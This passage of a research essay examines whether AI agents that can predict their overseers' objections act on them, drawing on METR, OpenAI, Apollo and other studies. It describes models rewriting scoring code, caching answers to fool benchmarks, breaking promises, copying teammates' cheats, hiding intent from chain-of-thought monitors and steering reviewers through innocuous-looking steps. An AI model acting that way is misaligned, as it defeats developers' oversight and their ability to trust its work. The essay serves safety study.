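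A follow-up experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, removed the story almost entirely. The prompt gave the model an instruction, and a separate field labelled "reward" contained a hint that a different answer would score better. The model followed the hint more often late in capability training than earlier. The same happened with the labels "score" and "grade", but not with "cost" or "loss", so the model was responding to the hint's meaning.

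The model was much worse at predicting oversight. In one version, the prompt warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. The researchers did read the reasoning, and found that the model sometimes decided the warning was a bluff and followed the hint anyway.

Critics object to the concept of metagaming itself. They argue that which thoughts fall outside the scenario's story depends on what the prompt's author intended, and the model has only the prompt. One author may not want the model to think about the grading, while another expects it to consider how a reader will assess its work, as any careful writer would. To work out what the author wants, the model has to think about the author, who is also outside the story.

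This objection is persuasive as a criticism of the label "metagaming". A coding agent that asks itself "will the developer run this on other inputs?" may be trying to write a program that works on them, or trying to find out whether the stored answers are safe to keep. Calling both metagaming hides the difference that matters most to the developer. But the objection doesn't undermine the measured increase, because the same model wrote about graders more often on the same tests as training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also accept that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

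Readers of the follow-up disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that a model that took such obvious bait was probably pursuing only the reward for the current task, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid revealing it. One of the researchers replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model's reasoning went through so many layers of what the developers might want it to think that it could support nearly any interpretation. Researchers can still test whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about its grader without knowing its motive.

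### The human simulator and the direct translator

Even if a model predicted a grader's scores perfectly, we wouldn't know which verdict it had learned to predict. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses a version of this problem about facts. It describes a system that predicts what security cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would make the footage look good by tampering with the cameras. The prediction system may contain the information that a diamond is gone even though the footage still shows it in its vault.

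The researchers want to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the prediction system's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for situations they can understand. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* puts into words what the prediction system takes to be true. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two reporters agree whenever the person is right.

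The same problem arises with verdicts. Suppose a developer has approved or rejected a large number of an agent's changes, and the agent learns to predict the decisions. One possible predictor gives the immediate verdict and corresponds to the human simulator. The other gives the informed verdict and corresponds to the direct translator:

| What the agent did | What the developer notices | Human simulator | Direct translator |
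|---|---|---|---|
| Found a faster algorithm | Correct results, faster program | Approve | Approve |
| Broke a feature | A failing test | Object | Object |
| Stored the answers in plain view | A list of answers in the code | Object | Object |
| Stored the answers in a file nobody opens | Correct results, "12 times faster" | Approve | Object |

The two predictors differ only in the last row. If the training data contain no cases like it, both fit perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

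If the data do contain such cases, they favour the wrong predictor. The human simulator predicts the developer's verdict only from what the developer sees, while the direct translator also uses facts that only the agent knows. Suppose the developer made 1,000 decisions and was fooled in 20 of them, and the informed verdict would have been the opposite each time. The human simulator matches all 1,000 recorded decisions, because they too were based only on what the developer saw, and the direct translator matches 980. Training that rewards agreement with the record will therefore penalise the direct translator for giving the informed verdict in the other 20.

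A developer could reverse this by investigating the 20 cases and correcting the record. The direct translator would then match all 1,000 and the human simulator would match 980. This works for stored answers, which anyone can find by opening the right file, but it doesn't help with deceptions that nobody can uncover.

Asking the system which predictor it uses doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a person asking an AI whether it is now completely honest. An AI that calculates what the person is most likely to believe would answer "yes", and so would an honest AI.

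Another idea is to reward a property that only the direct translator has. Its answers change with the hidden facts even when the person sees the same thing, so training could favour reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, describes a reporter whose answers would vary without revealing the hidden facts. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that the person considers open. For example, if the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a fast program contains stored answers, this reporter would report stored answers 5% of the time, whether or not there were any.

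These arguments show that a record of verdicts doesn't determine which predictor a system learns, but not that a language model will learn the human simulator. A language model has read many stories in which people get angry after discovering a deception, so it probably has some idea of informed verdicts before any developer grades its work. The SimpleToM results suggest a bias in that direction, since models often predicted that Mary would report mould she couldn't see. Training on an overseer's decisions could weaken that bias, because the model would lose reward each time it expected an objection that the overseer didn't make.

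### Which verdict the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues trained their model to predict an immediate verdict from GPT-5.4. This judge received the conversation and the answer, and sometimes other answers with human scores for comparison, but no information about how the model had produced its answer. The second phase of training teaches the model to predict the judge's scores, including any the judge got wrong. In the published examples, though, the model wasn't hiding anything. The judge knew more about rifles than the model did, so a direct translator and a simulator of the judge would have disagreed little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help a model anticipate automated oversight and game it.

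The judge in Ashley and colleagues' experiment was better informed, because it had the reference answers. A model that expected to write a plausible but wrong answer had to predict "bad" to be right, even if a reader without the reference answers would have accepted it. The judge's verdict was therefore close to an informed one on whether an answer was correct, but the judge had no special knowledge about conduct, such as whether the model had copied an answer from somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

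Metagaming mostly concerns the immediate verdict. A model that reasons about what hidden tests will detect is predicting what an actual grader will notice and miss. The same model may be able to predict what an informed person would think of its plan, but its reasoning about the tests doesn't show whether it can.

None of these experiments scored a model on both the immediate and the informed verdict on the same action.

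## Whether a predicted objection changes what the system does

Unlike an approval-directed agent, a language model may keep stored answers even when it correctly predicts that its developer will object to them. OpenAI's o3 did something similar in 2025.

### Cheating that o3 disowned

METR tested o3 on software development and AI research tasks. On one task, which asked for a fast program, o3 wrote code that interfered with the timing and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. On another, it replaced part of the scoring code so that any solution would get a perfect score.

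METR asked o3 whether the first of these plans fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted, so it didn't answer "no" every time it was questioned. Asking the same question about honest plans would be a useful check.

These answers came after o3 had produced the plan, so they don't show that it considered the user's view while planning. It might have been able to predict that view but not done so, like the models that predicted Mary's behaviour correctly only after a reminder of what she knew. METR's next experiment makes that explanation less likely. On a task to speed up a training script, the researchers tried four additions to the prompt, ran each one 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the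 task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

METR considers it possible that o3 treated the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and accepts that o3 could probably tell that the story about the scientists was contrived. But if o3 had thought loopholes were welcome, telling it not to cheat should have stopped it.

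Cheating was rare on most tasks. It occurred in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of them. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. (A few found easier methods, such as starting the clock late.)

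A small replication suggests that the threat of a penalty influenced o3 more than further information about what the user wanted. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten runs of the training-script task, and a model that judged the transcripts found that o3 cheated in all of them. Telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did rewriting the whole prompt more clearly. Warning it that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to 3 runs out of 10, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few runs.

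### Newer models

Models released later in 2025 also cheated, though they responded better to instructions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Every leading model they tested did so at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and two Claude models had the lowest. Explicitly forbidding the exploit, or letting the model withdraw from a task it could not complete, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

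In one of these settings, a customer service agent had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent that does this is using its prediction of the customer's rating to avoid being rated, rather than to give better service.

Some agents newer than o3 evidently still act in ways they know their overseers would object to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* summarises the finding that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article from an advocacy newsletter, gives METR's estimate that 16% of successful runs on the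 hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task and deceiving someone. The list doesn't show how common such incidents are, and METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

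A model that behaves well after predicting an objection might have behaved well without the prediction. To find out, researchers have to change the prediction and see whether the behaviour changes too. Prompting is an unreliable way to change it, because models often treat information in the prompt as possibly false. In OpenAI's metagaming experiments, for instance, a model sometimes dismissed a warning about human oversight as a bluff.

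Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed the beliefs by further training instead. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, which means letting behaviour depend on what one believes the grader rewards. Their method works like this:

1. Choose two ways of doing the same thing that have no moral significance, such as two styles of writing a loop in Python (a list comprehension and a for-loop).
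2. Write a large set of fake academic papers, news articles and textbooks which imply that graders reward comprehensions, while another authority, such as the developer, wants for-loops.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

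The difference between the copies is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

f is one of the two styles and ¬f is the other. The first term is how often f appears in the work of the copy trained to believe that the grader (G) prefers f and the developer (D) prefers ¬f. The second term is the same rate for the copy trained to believe the opposite. Suppose f is the use of comprehensions, and the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 35%. The gap is then 45 percentage points, which means the model tends to follow the grader. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

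The researchers included an opposing authority to rule out a more innocent explanation, that the model is trying to please the user. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might infer that users like comprehensions too, and write them for that reason. It can't infer this when the documents describe a user who wants for-loops. The researchers used three opposing authorities: the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation was a control, since a model has little reason to follow it.

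They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, without any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less. So the training mainly made o3 more responsive to the grader, rather than to authority in general.

The same happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16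 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, had a similar result.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to reward hack. In gpt-oss-120b, the training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned the hacking less deeply, it rose only from 2 to 15.

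The researchers also built three *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known flaw to test whether a method can detect it. They trained each to flatter one authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. It worked less well on three other sets of tasks for the model trained to flatter the user, which showed either almost no preference between the user and the grader or a slight preference for the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

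These results are good evidence that predicted verdicts can drive behaviour, as Christiano's argument requires. An approval-directed agent would also behave very differently under the two sets of documents, but it would side with its overseer, whereas o3 increasingly sided with the grader. In the benchmark case, a model that sides with the grader might leave out the stored answers if it believed the timing script penalised them, and keep them if it believed only the developer would object.

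The versions of o3 in this experiment had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved better. The experiment also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Other training can create a similar tendency. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning could make a model chase a displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even on kinds of task it had not trained on. Anthropic's results are more reassuring. Its safety assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that suppressing the models' internal representations of being graded mostly changed superficial habits of style and presentation, and did not noticeably increase serious misbehaviour.

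### What agents do after seeing a cheat accepted

Agents that work in teams can learn what a grader accepts by looking at each other's submissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The agents could read the overseer's objection in these instructions, so they did not have to predict it.

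Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The rates below come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
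| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed, with a penalty | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The cleanest evidence that agents respond to the grader comes from a condition with no cheat to copy. Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who saw an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The message did not explain how to cheat, and the rule against cheating was still there.

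If an overseer keeps accepting work that breaks a rule, an agent could also infer that the rule may no longer matter to the overseer. Vaid favours this explanation, partly because agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. But it can't explain why 68% copied the cheat after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Vaid's other explanation is that the teammate's code showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. This also fits the high rate of copying for cheats with no label.

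Warnings from honest agents helped mostly when the grader had not yet accepted a cheat. In one case, a teammate's message in the team chat made the objection explicit by naming the faulty test and the rule. After that message, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one they had seen the grader accept.

The habit didn't always last. When an agent moved on to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Much of the effect seems to depend on what is in the conversation, which developers can control more easily than a model's motives.

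Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a current model can predict or read an objection and act on it consistently, at least on this kind of task. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions a study of similar teams in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The difference could come from the training or the set-up.

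Cheating also spread through a shared record in another project. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that proved theorems and shared a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. One agent found a way to change a theorem's meaning without altering its text, so the automatic checker accepted fraudulent proofs. Other agents found these in the library while looking for good techniques.

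### Was understanding ever the hard part?

Long before these experiments, people argued about the gap between knowing and acting. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some observers thought its good sense about what people want undermined an older argument for worrying about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had long argued that human values are complicated and that an AI given a slightly wrong version of them could do terrible harm.

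Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a careful version of this point. He did not claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. He distinguished two problems that he thought MIRI had considered hard:

- writing down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
- getting an AI to care about maximising that function

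Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer. He stressed that the answers were available on request, because an AI that understood values but lied about them or said nothing would be no use for this purpose. He did not think GPT-4 solved the second problem, but he thought progress on the first should make MIRI more optimistic than before.

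Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". The complexity of human wishes mattered to his argument because developers would have to get all of it into what the AI *wanted*. He thought getting it into the AI's predictions was also necessary, but much easier. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, one of the essays Barnett had cited, saying that the essay was not about what an AI could understand.

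Part of the argument that followed was about what anyone could do with a model that gives good answers. One participant summarised Barnett's hope as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody would think that solved alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger knows almost nothing about the decision and can't absorb all the relevant information, while a language model can judge a plan using the same knowledge that produced it.

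A person who answers the phone can give only an immediate verdict, based on the caller's description. A model that judges its own plan can, in principle, take into account the stored answers that no one else has noticed, which matters for the informed verdict.

METR's results support both sides. When asked, o3 answered that its plan went against the user's wishes, which is the kind of usable answer Barnett had in mind. It still went on cheating, as Yudkowsky's distinction would suggest. But METR's tests did not require o3 to use that answer. A developer could add a program that asks the model "does this plan fit the user's intention?" before each action and blocks the action if the model answers "no". This would have stopped the first cheat every time if o3 had kept answering as it did. It would not have stopped the cheats that o3 rated acceptable, and a model that learned what the question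 was for might start answering "yes". So Barnett was right that such answers make new safeguards possible, but they are a smaller advance than a model that acts on them without being forced to.

Several people questioned whether predicting and wanting are easy to separate in language models. One asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them, given how little is known about what motivates a model. Vojta Kovarik thought that existing models did care about people's preferences, and that the real question was whether more powerful ones would do so *robustly*, including under much stronger pressure to reach a goal. Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports are consistent with Kovarik's view but don't favor it over the others.

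### Why training might miss the overseer

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has given a reason to expect that training won't connect a model's goals to its overseer's wishes, however well the model understands them. He considers a model that already knows a lot about the world, including its overseer. To make this model corrigible, training has to direct its goal at the right part of what it knows. If the goal is slightly off, Hubinger argues, the model will pursue the wrong thing and have no reason to correct itself. A deceptive model's goal doesn't have to be so precise. The model has some other goal, and does whatever training rewards because that protects the goal. When it discovers that training rewards something different, it changes its behaviour to match.

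In reply to Barnett, Hubinger put the point in terms of simplicity. Training tends to find simpler goals among those that produce good scores. A rough formula for how likely it is to find a goal g is

P(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g | W))

where K(g | W) is the number of bits needed to specify g for a model that already has the world model W. Suppose that "do what the overseer would endorse" takes 40 bits and "get a high score" takes 35. The second goal is then 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. A smarter model might need only 15 bits and 10, because it has better concepts to point to. Both goals have become much easier to specify, but the odds are still 32 to 1.

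The main weakness of the argument is that these numbers are invented and nobody can measure the real ones. Perhaps the overseer's wishes take fewer bits to specify than the score, since people write constantly about each other's wishes and rarely about graders. Hubinger himself thought language models gave some reason to update his view, because they were evidence that the goal of simply predicting text might be comparatively easy to specify. He also worried that many different long-term goals would lead a model to comply during training, so their combined probability could be high even if each was unlikely.

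Christiano's *Corrigibility* argues that an agent that aims only approximately at its overseer's preferences will usually want help correcting its aim, because the overseer would prefer that. Small errors would then shrink over time. This seems plausible for a coding agent that misjudges how much its developer cares about readable code, since it would still show them the code and accept a complaint. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares about the timing script's score, which would use the developer's complaint to learn what to hide.

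The growing grader gap in o3 is some evidence for Hubinger's concern, because training on scores made the model focus more on the score and less on the people who set the task. The gap isn't evidence of the deceptive long-term goals he also had in mind.

### Training models to act on the objection

If a model can recognise cheating, an obvious remedy is to have another model flag its cheats and penalise them in training. METR describes this approach and warns that it also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to catch. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised cheating that a monitor detected in a model's chain of thought, the model under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which concealment arose even though training penalised only the model's final actions, and then spread to tasks the model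 had not been trained on.

Højmark and colleagues also worry that a penalty may teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader penalises this cheat. The model would then behave better but still do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. METR prefers to fix the scoring flaw that made the cheat possible, so that the cheat gets no reward and the model has no monitor to evade.

A more direct method trains the model to consider the rules before it acts. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to consult a written specification against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a restriction, as part of its reasoning. This taught the model to use a prediction it could already make about what its overseers would object to. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested,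 and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at telling when it was being tested.

Anthropic tried almost the opposite, adding one line to the prompt during training that told the model reward hacking was acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes the company's researchers on the effect. They wanted to prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to hack. They hypothesise that a model has learned from human text that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model rewarded for cheating starts to behave like that sort of character. If the model had permission, exploiting a flaw would no longer imply a bad character.

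The added line removes the overseer's objection, so it doesn't teach a model to act on one. A model that exploits a flaw with permission doesn't practice predicting disapproval and carrying on regardless. The blogger wrote that relying on the wording of a prompt isn't a real fix. The line also leaves the model good at finding exploits, which it might still use when someone forbids them.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests that if a model still wants high scores, developers should give it them, in the hope that it will then concentrate on being useful. The paper's central case is a model that mostly wants to help, but does sloppy work on AI safety because it also wants to score well. For a coding agent, this might mean guaranteeing full marks whether or not the program gets faster. If the agent cares about both the score and the developer, only the developer's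 opinion would then influence its choice. The paper treats this as a fallback and prioritizes preventing the unwanted motive.

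## Where prediction fails: unfamiliar actions and search over many plans

Christiano set aside how reliable an agent's predictions of its overseer would be. If an agent thinks of one plan and checks it, a predictor that is usually right will usually be good enough. An agent that checks thousands of plans and picks the one the predictor rates highest is worse off, because the predictor may be wrong about that plan.

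### Choosing from 10,000 plans

Suppose a coding agent considers 10,000 ways to speed up a program, and the developer would object to 500 of them if they knew what the agent knows. The agent discards every plan it predicts the developer would object to. Its predictor misses 1% of the objectionable plans and never rejects an acceptable one, so 5 objectionable plans remain alongside 9,500 acceptable ones. If the agent picks one of the remaining plans at random, the chance that the developer would object to it is 5 in 9,505, or about 0.05%, compared with 5% without the predictor.

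In this example, the agent is searching for the program that runs fastest on a benchmark, and the predictor catches 99% of the objectionable plans but misses 5. A program that returns stored answers can run faster than any program that computes them. If all 5 missed plans outscore every acceptable plan, the agent will choose one of them every time, and the predictor won't have reduced the risk at all.

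That is the extreme case. In a milder one, the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the objectionable plans score somewhat higher on average:

| Average advantage of objectionable plans | Chance that the top-scoring survivor is objectionable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.5% |
| 2 standard deviations | 17% |
| 3 standard deviations | 67% |

These figures assume that the predictor's misses are independent of the score. The risk is higher if a plan clever enough to beat the benchmark is also hard to recognise as objectionable.

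Searching fewer plans reduces the risk of choosing an objectionable one. Among 100 plans, about 5 would be objectionable, and the predictor would catch all of them 95% of the time. In the larger search, the agent could pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of the plans that pass the predictor. Even if all 5 objectionable plans that the predictor missed were in that group of about 950, the risk would be 0.5%, though the program would be a little slower. Adding a second predictor that also missed 1% of objectionable plans would leave a 5% chance of any getting through, but only if the two predictors made unrelated mistakes.

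An approval-directed agent chooses actions only by their predicted rating, so it favours any action that its predictor overrates. A commenter on *Corrigibility* suggested that an agent should use a pessimistic estimate of each plan's value, and be more pessimistic the more plans it searches. For example, an unfamiliar plan might have a predicted rating of 9, give or take 3, and a familiar one 8, give or take 0.5. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives 3 and 7, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to language models' answers without retraining the model that scores them. Pessimism only helps if the predictor is uncertain about the plans it gets wrong, and it will also make the agent reject some good new ideas.

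### Searching against learned judges

Researchers have studied the same problem in *best-of-N* selection, where a model writes N answers, a learned judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the chosen answer as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

Here u is an answer's rank by score among the answers the model might give, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that rank. The rest of the formula is the weight that selection gives each rank. With 64 candidates, 47% of the weight is on the top 1% of scores, so a judge could be excellent on the other 99% of answers and still choose badly because of errors in that top 1%.

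Whether more search helps depends on the judge's errors, because a very high score could come from an excellent answer or a large error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better answer. If huge errors are more common (if their distribution has "heavy tails"), an extreme score is almost no evidence of a good answer, and with enough search the chosen answer is no better than a random one. It can even be worse than random if the judge makes its largest errors on bad answers. An agent's predictor might have this error pattern if it had learned from a lot of ordinary conduct and very little deception. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this pattern, search did harm even though the judge's ranking accuracy was 83%.

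Real judges mostly did better than this. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of judge and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as good as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming. With the judge Eurus-RM-7B, choosing from 32 programs instead of 2 lowered the share of correct choices by 5.9 percentage points.

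These results can't show that a larger search would be safe. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 0.01% of scores has almost no effect until the search covers thousands of candidates. How an answer is presented to the judge can also affect accuracy. With Tulu-3 8B as the judge, accuracy didn't clearly decline in larger searches when the judge was given mathematics questions with their answers. When it was given only the answers, in a different chat layout, accuracy fell by 6 points as the search grew from 4 answers to 256. The decline mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout and masked the question, so the unfamiliar layout may have mattered more than the missing question.

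Training against a judge can have a much larger effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges, which played no part in the training, also accepted more of its wrong answers:

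| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judging itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The last row shows why a second predictor may help less than the arithmetic suggests. Before training, 44% of the wrong answers were accepted by all three judges, compared with about 24% if their mistakes had been unrelated. After Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three at once, a fourth judge that was not involved in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

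Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first. The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right can get few wrong answers approved. When the model could reason and got most problems right, the gap was about 9 points instead of 74. An agent working on problems at the edge of its ability is closer to the low-accuracy case.

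Selection alone produced a similar gap in programming. When a judge chose among 16 programs instead of taking the first, the gap between its approval and the programs' true success rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

Optimising a prompt can also exploit a judge. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of keywords the judge rewarded. The phrases added nothing to the explanations, but the scores went up. Another judge agreed with 80% of the labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but with 51.9% on the full set of 54. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that a model rather than a person labelled the other 39, so the labels may account for some of that drop. This review finds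 exploitation under training, selection and prompting, but no single law that predicts how severe it will be.

Most of these judges assessed whether an answer was correct, not whether an overseer would object to it, so the percentages don't transfer to an agent's predictions about its developer. The same mechanism still applies to those predictions, because it requires only an imperfect learned score and a search that selects for high scores.

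### Harmless steps that add up to a deception

In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI described how a system might deceive people even though its developers had trained it to drop any thought that resembled deception. He called the problem *deep deceptiveness*. In his story, an AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab:

1. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people are reading the instructions, but its training stops it from thinking about how to avoid review.
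2. It treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle and looks for a pattern in them.
3. The pattern begins to point to the people, and the trained block interrupts the analysis.
4. A process that deals with stalled work restates the problem as an abstract network, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and for routing data. The network includes numbers for how carefully each person checks. The block has never had to work on networks.
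5. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday.

People then approve, without checking, instructions that they would otherwise have examined, and the AI has had no thought that the block detects as deceptive. Soares argues that this is hard to train away because the usefulness of deceiving people is a fact about the world, and a good problem-solver finds useful facts in many ways. Developers want each habit in the story, such as looking at a problem from another angle. He calls the story fanciful and expects real cases to look different.

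A coding agent could do something similar with more familiar steps. It first adds a cache to the program, which is good practice. A week later it adds a file of sample results "for testing", and then it makes the cache load that file when the program starts. A reviewer might approve each change, even though together they make the program return stored answers to the benchmark.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter proposed a check that judges whole plans and also applies to the agent's own methods. A plan to "get the results of deception without technically deceiving anyone" would count as deceptive. The agent would keep restating its plan in different terms and asking whether anyone was being misled. Another commenter replied that the agent finds deceptive strategies through the same search it uses to learn biology, so a check strict enough to block those strategies would also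 block much of that learning.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, thought the story was bound to end badly because the AI used its intelligence only to build the microbe. If it wanted to be honest just as strongly, it would look for ways its plan might mislead people and be pleased to find and fix them. Byrnes didn't claim to know how to train such a desire reliably. A critic doubted that the desire would survive, since "build this microbe" is a definite goal, while "avoid deception" covers a huge range of conduct with unclear limits. Byrnes saw no reason two competing desires couldn't stay in balance.

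*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a case from 2000 in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms couldn't think, but they evolved to stop reproducing during the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main environment instead. The essay argues that an AI in Soares's position could realise that people were being deceived, but wouldn't think about it unless its goals included not deceiving them.

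This seems right, and it leaves Christiano's claim about how easy prediction is mostly intact. Soares's story shows that checking individual thoughts is a weak safeguard. It doesn't show that the AI would answer wrongly if someone described the whole plan and asked "would the lab's staff object if they knew why you chose that weekday?" The coding agent could probably see what its three changes do together. But someone has to ask about them together, and the description has to include the reason for the timing or the contents of the file. Over months of work by several agents, it may be that nobody writes that description. A check on whole plans is also a predictor that makes mistakes, so a search over many plans can find plans it misjudges.

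### Influence on the overseer's own views

An agent can predict its overseer's every verdict correctly and still change what the overseer wants. Suppose a developer would rate a fast but hard-to-read program 2 out of 10. The agent's weekly reports always open with the speed gains and mention readability last, if at all, and each report raises that rating by 0.1. After 50 reports, the developer would rate the same program 7, as the agent correctly predicts, even though no report contained a falsehood or prompted an objection.

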